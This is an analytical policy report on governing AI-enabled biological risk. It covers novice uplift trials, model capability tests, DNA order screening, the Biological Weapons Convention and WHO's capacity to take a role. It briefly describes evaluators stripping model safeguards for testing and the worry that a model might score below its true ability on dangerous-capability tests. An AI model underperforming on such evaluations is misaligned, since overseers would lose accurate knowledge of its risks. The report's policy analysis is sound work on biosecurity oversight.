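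By July 2026 two proposals were under discussion. Under the African group's model, countries would keep control of their samples and raw data and give access through a network of national and regional institutions. The European Union's model would connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules. Buder reports that both would use legally binding terms for users and permanent identifiers that link a sample to its sequences. Both would also require an agreement on biosafety and permitted transfers before a sample goes to a specialised laboratory. That would meet part of what the signatories wanted. The two sides still disagreed on whether access to data should be open or require registration, and whether users could download raw data.

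Having researchers report dangerous experiments to WHO, as the letter requests, would be a much bigger change. WHO's 2022 framework leaves oversight of such experiments to institutions and governments, whereas under this proposal WHO would hold a register of some of the world's riskiest research. The register would be valuable for spotting AI-assisted experiments if researchers had to say how they designed a pathogen, but it would also be a tempting target for hackers.

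Governments have made slow progress since. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported for Third World Network that in September they discussed the laboratory network, the databases and the meaning of "pathogens with pandemic potential". The draft definition covers any pathogen that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Because it depends on what a pathogen can do, it could include one designed with AI. Negotiators were also still considering a list of pathogens, which would be easier to apply but would omit new designs. It therefore matters that the draft would keep any list non-exhaustive.

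Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks in November, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). The November round, the ninth, also ended without agreement. news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reports that negotiators plan further rounds in January, February and March 2027, before the Assembly in May. Until they finish, users of public pathogen databases face only the rules that each database or country sets.

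## What controlling AI-enabled biological risk involves, and who does it now

WHO's biosecurity work concerns laboratories, pathogens and outbreaks. Controlling AI-enabled biological risk also requires finding out what AI models can do and deciding who may use them. How much effort that deserves depends on uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what people could do without it. Researchers have only recently begun to measure uplift with people working in real laboratories.

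### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence comes from a trial by Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that stood in for stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the trial did not test how well those safeguards work.

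Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). These results show no sign that the models helped, but nine successes are too few to rule it out. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

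The partial results were slightly better for people with language models, who outperformed the internet group on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive and growing. With language models, 69% of people succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 14 would with a language model, though the plausible range is 7 to 26. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

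The trial was easier than a real attempt because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the stages into one project. But it may also understate the danger, because participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, funded the trial. Each had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

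People have disagreed about why the models helped so little. Better models might help if the obstacle was bad advice, but would not change much if it was hands-on skill. In November 2026, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, re-examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), looked at a task that depended on choosing the right materials, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with language models as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials with the right method, which makes the success rate 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

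The reanalysis makes bad advice a more likely explanation, at least for that task. It does not show that the other participants would have succeeded with better advice, since those who chose correctly may have been more able. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current models, though only a new trial could show how much more they help.

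### What tests of the models show

Models look much stronger in written tests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Novices using language models scored 28% in a study published in February 2026, while the newest models at the time scored 55% to 61% on their own. The figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but novices seem to get much less out of a model than it can provide because they don't know what to ask or which answer to trust.

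Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write procedures for making viruses and bacteria from genetic material. That month, two RAND scientists showed that commercial models could help with a particularly difficult stage of making a virus. These results concern the quality of the help, not whether a novice could use it.

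Companies have nevertheless acted on such results. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That threshold is deliberately cautious, since a model can cross it without evidence that a novice would succeed. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets one threshold at giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat, and a higher one at helping experts create a dangerous new threat. Each company writes its own thresholds, so two companies could test similar models and reach different conclusions.

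Current AI agents have weaknesses in laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratories' actual decisions. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. Such hints could come from an expert user but probably not from a novice. The test, from the company Gamow Labs, measured ordinary research rather than misuse, and each agent tried each task only once.

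In a 2026 *Science* paper summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, King and colleagues used biological AI models trained on millions of genomes to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the viruses worked. A mixture of them also overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus, which could be useful in medicine. In a commentary, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke wrote that AI can now be used to compose viral genomes, but that the governance to steer this ability safely does not exist. The experiment shows that skilled scientists can get working designs from such models, but it gives little information about viruses that infect people or about what an unskilled person could do.

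Nobody seems to have published laboratory trials of novices using 2026 models, experienced scientists using biological AI models, or AI agents that plan a project from start to finish. Experienced scientists may be more worrying than novices because they can recognise a wrong answer, but they are harder to test because realistic tasks would come closer to dangerous work. Governments therefore have to set rules without knowing how large the risk is. The evidence is probably strong enough to justify testing and inexpensive safeguards, but it is weaker support for measures that would slow a lot of legitimate research.

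### Seven tasks

Controlling the risk involves at least seven tasks. The last column of the table shows where international work is missing, and so where a WHO role could add something.

| Task | Information needed | Who decides now | International work now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the threat | Research on capabilities; intelligence on who wants to cause harm | National governments | Expert reviews of published evidence |
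| Test models for dangerous capabilities | Access to the model; secret test questions; laboratory trials | Developers, sometimes with government institutes | Shared methods, but no tests on behalf of all governments |
| Decide on release and safeguards | Test results; likely benefits and misuse | Developers, under legal duties in the EU | None beyond the EU |
| Control access to biological data | Which data make a model dangerous; who wants them | Databases and developers | WHO talks on sharing pathogens; no rules on training models |
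| Screen DNA orders | The sequence; the customer's identity and purpose | Suppliers, and some governments | A voluntary industry protocol |
| Detect and trace outbreaks | Disease reports; samples; records from laboratories, suppliers and developers | Health agencies, police and intelligence services | WHO and the UN, but nobody collects developers' records |
| Respond | Cause, spread and treatment; any model that helped | National governments | WHO on health; nobody on restricting a model |

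### Assessing the threat and testing models

Threat assessment needs biologists and AI researchers, who can judge what a model makes possible, and intelligence agencies, which may know whether anyone is trying to do it. Governments use these assessments to decide how much to spend on defence and how strict to make their rules. The closest thing to an international assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with the support of about 30 governments. It covers published research, so it cannot include secret intelligence or test results that developers keep private.

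To test a model, testers first define the dangerous capability and write questions or tasks that stand in for it. They then remove or weaken the model's safeguards, so that refusals do not hide its capabilities, and compare the results with a threshold. This requires deep access that only the developer can provide. Developers do most of this work themselves, often with help from groups such as SecureBio. The UK's institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test some models, but they depend largely on companies' voluntary cooperation.

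National AI institutes belong to a network that compares testing methods. A country without such an institute has no reliable way to check a company's claims, although an outbreak could reach it just as easily. This gap is international and would be hard to fill. A testing body would need secure computers, the trust of developers, and specialists whom companies also want to hire. It would also have to keep its test questions secret, even from the governments that fund it.

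### Release and safeguards

Once tests show that a model may be dangerous, a developer can delay it, filter questions and answers, check users' identities or give the full version only to approved researchers. It can also decide whether to let people download the model, a step that is much harder to reverse. These choices mean weighing a small chance of a very large harm against benefits to millions of ordinary users. In most countries, the company that profits from the release makes that judgement.

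The European Union has gone further. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes biological weapons among the risks. The European Commission supervises compliance and can fine companies, including American ones that offer models in Europe. The EU rules are the clearest example of binding control over general-purpose models, but they may not cover a specialised biological model trained by a university, because it is not general-purpose.

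No international body can require tests before release, or tell a developer to withdraw a model. WHO's recommendations on audits are not binding.

### Biological data

A model that designs genomes has to learn from genomes, so controlling the data is one way of limiting what it can do. Someone has to work out which data add most to the danger and who has a good reason to use them. Database operators then decide what to publish, and developers decide what to train on. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from many forms of life, voluntarily left out viruses that infect animals and plants, but another developer could include them.

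American law on biological data has mostly addressed theft and espionage. The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025, restricts federal agencies and people who receive federal money from using certain foreign biotechnology companies. According to Christensen's *BIOSECURE Act* (2026), lawmakers worried that foreign adversaries could obtain information such as Americans' genomes. An earlier executive order also aims to keep such data from hostile countries. In September 2026 members of Congress introduced a bill that would treat systems holding genetic data as critical infrastructure and have a cybersecurity agency protect them, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026). These measures would do little about a developer who lawfully downloads public pathogen sequences and trains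 a model on them.

The Pandemic Agreement's annex, which is still being negotiated, may lead to registration for some pathogen data, but it would not decide which data are safe for training AI models. No international body seems to have that job. WHO would have a stronger claim to part of it than to testing models, because judging which features of a pathogen are dangerous takes expertise in biology and public health.

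### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which can refuse to turn a dangerous design into physical material. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes that responsible suppliers, including his own company, compare ordered sequences with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find something worrying, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the order.

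Companies developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, after scientists built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Many suppliers now follow a common protocol from an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. A Geneva non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, offers free screening software. Participation is voluntary, so a careful supplier can lose a sale to one that skips the checks. Gammack shares the concern of the Pandemic Agreement's critics that screening by comparison with known sequences can miss AI-designed ones. Better screening would have to predict what a sequence does, which is difficult and will probably produce more false alarms.

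The United States moved from advice towards enforcement on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main requirements. Researchers who receive federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. Benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory will have to block any job that an approved system has not authorised.

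A researcher who breaks the rules could immediately lose federal funding and be ineligible for up to five years. But the policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals that use no federal money. People planning an attack may be the least likely to apply for federal grants. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier and sales to foreign customers.

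The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June open letter for compulsory screening, described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Ossoff (2026), a US senator, quoted the letter's warning that the "knowledge barriers" to biological weapons could "meaningfully erode" when he raised the issue with the White House. The letter was easy for AI executives to support because most of the cost would fall on DNA companies, but leaders of those companies signed too. Suppliers that already pay for screening would benefit if their competitors had to do the same.

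Screening DNA orders is attractive because it works regardless of which AI model, if any, somebody used, but it depends on almost every supplier taking part. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. It wants more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines for making it, to screen orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through, so any international body that checked compliance would have to be careful about publishing the results.

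Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand to develop their own rules, and argues that American requirements may spread because foreign suppliers want American customers. Trade could well spread these requirements faster than a treaty, but it would have less effect on a supplier that sells only in countries without such rules. Apart from WHO's recommendations on smallpox DNA, no intergovernmental body sets limits on what suppliers may make, so a common list of dangerous sequences or a minimum standard would add to existing controls.

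### Detecting, tracing and responding

If prevention fails, national health agencies have to notice the outbreak, identify the pathogen and treat people, and WHO helps with detection and coordination. Police and intelligence services try to find out who caused a deliberate outbreak. Laboratory samples can show whether somebody engineered a pathogen, but not who was responsible. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, quoted in another edition of Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, says that the United States is still not fully ready to attribute the next biological attack, and that AI could help create agents that escape current methods. AI could also help investigators. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can distinguish natural pathogens from AI-engineered ones.

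Investigators may need records from a DNA supplier or an AI developer in another country. Each government can use its own courts, and the EU receives reports of serious incidents under its AI rules. But no international body can collect such records or warn developers elsewhere that someone has used a model in an attack. Developers would need that warning quickly, because the same person might try other companies' models. Even a voluntary reporting channel would help, as long as it kept sensitive details from the public.

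Much of the response, including diagnosis, isolation, vaccines, drugs and clear advice, would be the same whatever caused the outbreak. The Commission also wants the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics and developing medical countermeasures, according to the Atlantic Council brief. These investments would also help against natural outbreaks, so they make sense even to people who doubt the evidence on uplift. But they rely on national agencies having enough staff, and the *Washington Post* reported in 2026 that the Trump administration's biodefence team had dwindled.

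### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC, the existing treaty on deliberate biological harm, bans developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling microbes and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans the means of delivering them as weapons. The ban depends on purpose, not technique, so it also applies to pathogens designed with AI. Governments must prohibit such weapons on their own territory. But an AI model is neither a microbe nor a toxin, and a company that releases a model for ordinary users is not developing a weapon. The treaty has no specific rules for testing or releasing models.

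The BWC also has no verification body. In the 1990s governments began to negotiate a binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001. The treaty's permanent office, the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, has only about four people, who organise meetings and help governments exchange information. It has neither the authority nor the staff to inspect laboratories. Even so, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that biological weapons have not become as widespread as many commentators feared, and gives the BWC much of the credit.

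President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would pioneer an AI-based system to verify the treaty, according to Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*. AI could plausibly search research papers, trade records and governments' declarations for unusual patterns. But secret weapons programmes are rare compared with ordinary biology, so even an accurate system could flag mostly innocent laboratories. Suppose five of 10,000 laboratories work on weapons, and an AI system flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag about 100 innocent laboratories and four or five guilty ones. Inspectors would still need the right to visit all of them, and some governments would refuse entry.

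Since 2022, a working group of governments has been discussing verification, confidence-building, scientific advice, cooperation and the treaty's institutions. It decides by consensus, so one government can block the result. It failed to adopt its final report in December 2025, and Guthrie (2025) reported that governments agreed to continue in 2026. At the group's August meeting, its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, cited AI-designed viruses as a sign that capabilities might advance faster than governments' ability to prevent misuse. He spent much of the first day trying to persuade delegates to confirm wording they had already accepted informally. From Wednesday, most of the work took place in small groups negotiating the points still in dispute.

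By the end of that session governments had agreed 93.5% of the draft text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but every part remains provisional until they adopt the whole. They still disagreed about trade restrictions and the role of consensus in the new bodies. On verification, the draft would set up another group to continue the discussion, and the United States had raised questions about references to legally binding arrangements. An American government that wants AI-based verification may therefore still resist binding rules on it.

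The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that the process could implode without agreement. Some delegates have begun privately discussing strengthening controls through another forum. If the group succeeds, the treaty's 2027 review conference could set up a scientific advisory mechanism whose review group would report to governments every year. Governments could then regularly discuss how AI affects biological weapons. If the 2027 conference only starts a process to set up the mechanism, governments might have to wait until the next conference, in 2032.

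## What would carry over from AI in health, and what would not

Many governments cannot test AI models themselves, and the BWC's permanent office is tiny. WHO is far larger and has worked on AI for years, so it may seem well placed to fill some of these gaps. Whether it could do so depends partly on what would carry over from its work on AI in health. This section considers WHO's expertise, testing methods, company contacts, reach, reputation and resources separately, because some of these strengths come from its other work.

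### Expertise

WHO relies on different outside experts for AI ethics and for dual-use research. None of the 21 members it listed for its AI ethics group in January 2024 belonged to its dual-use advisory group. The ethics group included Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Kenneth Goodman, who works on bioethics at the University of Miami. The dual-use group's listed members include the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the head of the Dutch biosecurity office. At least five members of the dual-use group had helped write the 2022 life-sciences framework.

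The best argument for using the ethics group is that it has spent months on general-purpose models and on who should answer for their faults, which few biosecurity experts have done. But its members mostly know about problems such as hospital tools that treat patients unfairly. Testing whether a chatbot helps a novice make a virus takes both biologists and people who test AI models for a living. WHO's dual-use group has biologists who can judge whether a proposed change to a virus is dangerous, but nobody in either group holds a post that obviously involves testing models for dangerous capabilities.

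The WHO staff who worked on the two documents were more closely connected than the two expert groups. The Research for Health department, under its director John Reeder, helped to produce both. Andreas Reis of its ethics unit and Sameer Pujari again led the work on the LMM guidance. Emmanuelle Tuerlings prepared the 2022 framework in the department's emerging technologies unit, under Anna Laura Ross. The framework's acknowledgements list Reis among 13 headquarters colleagues who gave technical advice.

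A few outside experts also took part in WHO's work on both AI in health and biological risk. Jerome Singh, a member of the AI ethics group, attended a consultation on the framework in March 2021. Keymanthri Moodley joined WHO's discussions of dual-use research in 2020 and later reviewed the LMM guidance.

The clearest joint product is a journal article on whether research ethics committees should help oversee dual-use research, by Guraiib, Ross and colleagues, including Reis (2024), in *Oversight of Dual-Use Research*. The article shows that WHO's ethicists and biosecurity staff can work together, but it covers the 2022 framework, not AI models.

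Biosecurity experts have been learning about AI without WHO's ethics group. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a network of science academies, describes a trial run of scientific advice for the BWC in which participants met in Trieste to consider how AI might affect biosecurity. One of the rapporteurs, Maria Espona, belongs to WHO's dual-use group, and the chair, Peter McGrath, had contributed to the 2022 framework.

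WHO can also draw on the expertise of its collaborating centres, outside institutions that it designates to support its work. In 2025 it designated the Digital Ethics Centre at Delft University of Technology for AI governance in health, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). It had already designated the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security for global health security, and that center's deputy director, Anita Cicero, sits on the dual-use group. For advice on AI and pandemics, WHO would probably ask Johns Hopkins, which has already published on the subject and whose contact with WHO came through biosecurity.

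WHO's 2025 restructuring may have separated the two lines of work further. WHO created its digital health department in 2019 inside the Science Division, according to the Geneva Internet Platform. Its successor, which also covers AI, is now in the Health Systems Division, according to the World Health Summit's *Alain Labrique* page. When a UN commission on science and technology collected views on AI in November 2025, this department wrote WHO's contribution (WHO, 2025). Questions about AI therefore seem to go first to people who work on health systems.

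WHO lists Sylvie Briand as Chief Scientist and, temporarily, as head of health systems, access and data, so one official currently oversees both divisions. She previously directed WHO's department for epidemic and pandemic preparedness, so she would be well placed to bring the two groups together. Her successor in the health systems post may be less interested in doing so.

### Tests

With ITU, WHO helped develop a method for testing AI health tools on secret data, without relying on the developers' own figures. Independence and secrecy also matter in dangerous-capability tests, but testing a chatbot for such capabilities differs in most other respects from testing an X-ray reader.

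| | Diagnostic accuracy of an X-ray reader | Dangerous capabilities of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What testers measure | How many ill and healthy people the tool classifies correctly | How well the model does tasks that stand in for causing harm, and how much it helps people do them |
| What they compare it with | Confirmed diagnoses | What similar people achieve without the model |
| What a high score means | A reason to use the tool | A reason to delay or restrict the model |
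| Who may see the results | Ideally everyone | The developer, testers and some officials; the public gets a summary |
| Why the data need security | To protect patients and stop developers training on the test | To stop developers training on the test and attackers learning from it |
| Access to the model | The product as sold | Often a version without safeguards |

The most important difference is probably what a high score means. A company selling an X-ray reader wants a high score, so testers worry that it trained the tool on the test images. A company hoping to release a chatbot may prefer a low score on questions about viruses, so testers have to worry that the model scored below its ability, perhaps because some safeguards remained in place or their prompts were poor. The benchmarking method that WHO and ITU developed was not meant for this problem.

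WHO's ordinary medical work may be more useful here than its AI work. A trial of uplift resembles a drug trial in which the treatment is access to a model, and WHO's guideline writers are used to weighing such trials. They would also recognize that a convincing answer requires a large trial. Few novices finished the core tasks in the 2025 trial, with or without language models. By the usual statistical standard, a trial would need about 870 people, 435 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 10%. That is nearly six times as many people as took part in 2025, and each would have to work in a laboratory for weeks.

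WHO could reasonably advise on how to design and report such trials. Running one for every important new model would be far beyond its capacity, and the evaluation group in its joint initiative does not test individual health tools. Specialists also have no settled method for WHO to copy. In 2025 RAND wrote that scientists and policymakers still lacked a comprehensive understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities in biology and of how much harm they might enable.

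### Contacts with AI companies

WHO heard from Google and Tencent while preparing its 2021 guidance. For the 2024 guidance, nobody in the expert group and none of the eight outside reviewers worked for a company known for building general-purpose models. This independence made it easier for WHO to criticise such companies. It wrote, for example, that their voluntary commitments could reduce some risks in the short term but were no alternative to government oversight.

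Testing for dangerous capabilities requires a closer relationship with the developer, which has to hand over an unusual version of its model and trust the tester with commercial secrets. WHO's rules make this harder, because members of the dual-use group must be free of even apparent conflicts of interest, which would probably exclude most employees of AI companies. The rule also makes the group's advice more credible, and WHO could still invite company staff to speak.

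Other organisations already have these contacts. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that RAND and NTI held beside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. About 25 experts from governments, industry and research discussed AI safety institutes and the governance of AI in biology, including the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. WHO could host similar meetings, and as an intergovernmental body it could invite more health ministries. It would add little technical expertise unless it first hired people who understood the tests.

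### Reach into poorer countries

WHO has better access to poorer governments than any AI institute. Each Member State has one vote in the Assembly, and WHO's country offices work with health ministries. NTI's *Risky Business*, a study of 141 countries in the Global South, shows the need. Only 27%, about 38 countries, had national AI strategies, and none of the strategies dealt with biosecurity. The African Union's draft AI policy and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' AI guide also left it out. NTI counted the national strategies before the Paris summit, so some governments have probably published theirs since.

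Health ministries that already use WHO's advice on AI could be a good place to raise AI-enabled biological risk. WHO's joint work with ITU has expanded its network. The first meeting of their focus group, in 2018, drew 103 people, according to ITU, and the first meeting of its successor drew almost four times as many. In 2025 WHO Europe supported countries on data, AI and digital health through missions, workshops and briefings.

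WHO's biosecurity staff have their own network, which includes people who handle pathogens. In December 2024 they briefed 66 laboratory scientists and experts on the 2022 framework at an online meeting, according to WHO India's *Harnessing innovation and fostering responsible use of life sciences* (2025). WHO's access to governments and laboratories comes mostly from its membership and country offices, which it had long before it worked on AI.

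WHO's access to poorer governments would also do little to help control models that companies build elsewhere. NTI therefore advises these governments to press for regulation in the countries where developers work. It suggests doing so through its own AI-Bio Global Forum and the AI summits, and does not mention WHO. A vote at WHO would still give poorer countries a more formal say than an invitation to a forum, but only on matters that WHO governs.

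WHO can also offer countries less help than before. WHO Africa reports that a 13% fall in its region's approved base budget affected the technical support its offices could give them.

However, WHO could soon address biological misuse with little extra work. Its next global strategy on digital health will cover 2028 to 2033, according to Transform Health (2026), a coalition that campaigns on health data. Member States could ask WHO to include a section on such misuse, with advice for ministries that have no AI strategy. WHO's AI staff would be the natural choice to manage this, provided biosecurity experts wrote the section.

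### Trust

WHO's work on AI in health depends on countries being willing to share health data. If WHO also helped police identify people who misused an AI model, some ministries might share less. The dispute with China over data on the origin of COVID-19 suggests that governments may withhold information that others could use to blame them.

WHO already deals with security organisations. It set up an advisory group on health and security in 2019, and under WHO's *Terms of Reference for the Technical Advisory Group on Health Security Interface* (2025), the group advises on platforms for sharing information with law enforcement, military health staff and others. Nobody seems to have measured whether this has made countries less open. That risk would depend on the task, since advising a government on how to audit models requires no patient data, whereas tracing an attacker might require confidential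 records from several countries.

Openness helps build trust in laboratory safety. *Building trust through transparency in biorisk management* (Madad and Lentzos, 2024), by two members of the dual-use group, supports that approach. Openness is harder to apply to AI models, because testers cannot publish everything they learn about a model's ability to cause harm. WHO would have to persuade Member States to trust conclusions based on evidence that most of them could not see.

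WHO lost its top donor when the United States withdrew, according to Bloomberg Government's *WHO to Cut Jobs Amid ‘Significant’ Funding Constraints* (2026). American AI companies therefore have little reason to give WHO secret test results, and their government might object if they did. In 2025, China promised WHO $50 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nations approve WHO membership fee increase as US exit squeezes budget*. Officials in Washington could easily cite that promise as a reason not to share sensitive material, though it does not show that China influences WHO's technical work.

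### Staff and money

WHO does not seem to publish a current headcount or budget for its digital health and AI department. Older figures would be hard to compare with current ones, since WHO merged several areas of work in 2025. Health Policy Watch's *WHO's Samira Asma reportedly leaving Tedros leadership team* described a plan to put digital health, AI, health statistics and the international classification of diseases into one department, and called the mandate "so broad as to be difficult to unravel". Devex's *WHO names new directors in ongoing restructure* reported that Alain Labrique, who had run digital health, became director of the merged department.

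WHO's budget gives little information about its spending on AI because it sorts money by intended result. In WHO's *Outputs 2026-27*, one result covers countries' digital health and information systems. Another combines support for digital health with research, innovation and manufacturing, and neither shows how much goes to AI.

Staffing figures for the whole organisation at least show the pressure on the department. WHO's workforce fell by nearly 10% in 2025, to 8,569, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly recap*. That count still included many people whose posts had been abolished. Health Policy Watch's *Two WHO officials dropped in May from senior leadership team* forecast about 7,360 staff by mid-2026. Low- and mid-level professionals, who probably draft much of WHO's guidance, were among the hardest hit. Headquarters in Geneva, where the AI department is based, was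 due to shrink by 28%, according to Health Policy Watch's *The machine in Geneva's basement*.

WHO's base budget, which pays for its regular programmes, is $4.2 billion for 2026–27, down from the $5.3 billion originally planned. The amount for headquarters fell 23% from the previous two years, from $1,468 million to $1,125 million, according to WHO Africa's *Programme Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The same budget adds $140 million for global technical centres. If these centres have taken over work from headquarters, the reduction is closer to 14%.

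WHO has avoided a worse crisis because governments agreed to raise their compulsory contributions. By February 2026 it had found about 85% of the money for its core budget, but Tedros said the rest would be "hard to mobilise", according to UN News (2026). Little of WHO's voluntary funding is available for new priorities. Think Global Health reports that WHO used $2.5 billion in pledges for its programme budget, and that 8% of this, about $200 million, was fully flexible or tied only to a broad theme.

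Work on AI and biological risk would therefore probably need its own donor. Canada's foreign ministry, which supported the 2022 framework, now seems a more likely donor than the US Department of Defense. Experience with health AI might make WHO's proposal more convincing, but it would not provide the money or the people.

### The case for building on the AI work

People fall ill in the same way whether a pathogen came from a bat or was designed by an AI model, and WHO has duties in either case. It seems odd to give WHO so much responsibility after an outbreak and no role in preventing one.

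WHO has already advised companies that build general-purpose models and asked governments to audit those models during development. It could add biological misuse to the audits it already recommends, without needing a new relationship with governments or having to work out afresh who is responsible for a model. Poorer countries would also have a vote on its work, which no company or national AI institute offers them.

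The main objection to this case is that treating the victims of a danger does not qualify an agency to control its source. WHO can help victims of a chemical attack, but a separate organisation enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Supporters can answer that WHO has long worked on prevention in biology too, for example by inspecting the laboratories that hold smallpox. This is a good answer to anyone who wants WHO to deal only with patients. But WHO's authority over smallpox came from its campaign against the disease, so the example does not support basing a role in AI-enabled biological risk on its AI ethics work.

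Some biosecurity officials see the two lines of work as related. In the Global Health Security Agenda's *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a working group supports the 2022 framework and, in the same paragraph, commends WHO for the LMM guidance. For safeguards on AI models themselves, however, the group relies on NTI's proposals, including an international forum on AI and biology. It also names the BWC and INTERPOL as partners for dealing with emerging technologies. Its praise for the LMM guidance is therefore weak evidence that it would want WHO to oversee AI models.

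A stronger argument is that WHO's advice should be consistent. Its recommendation of wide access to publicly funded models can conflict with its laboratory guidance, which asks developers not to increase biological risks. WHO could remove the conflict by adding a dangerous-capability test to its LMM guidance. This would require no new legal powers, and even people who oppose a wider role for WHO should support it.

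### The case for keeping the AI work to health care

Opponents of a wider role can point out that WHO wrote its AI guidance for hospitals, regulators and patients, and that it covers almost nothing about people who want to cause an outbreak. Citing the guidance as evidence of WHO's competence could mislead a ministry into believing that a model was safe in every sense because its developer had followed WHO's recommendations, when WHO had never considered biological misuse.

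WHO could reply that it can revise the guidance, and that it recognised the danger only five months later, in its laboratory guidance. That shows the omission is easy to correct. But biosecurity experts would have to make the correction, which also supports the view that WHO's AI work is not the important qualification for the role.

Promoting AI and controlling it can also conflict. WHO's joint initiative with ITU and WIPO aims to make AI a normal part of health care. Suppose a company's model is the best available for diagnosing patients in rural clinics, but tests show that it also gives dangerous help with viruses. WHO's digital health staff would have a reason to want the model in clinics, while its biosecurity staff would want restrictions. A public dispute could embarrass WHO and delay a useful tool.

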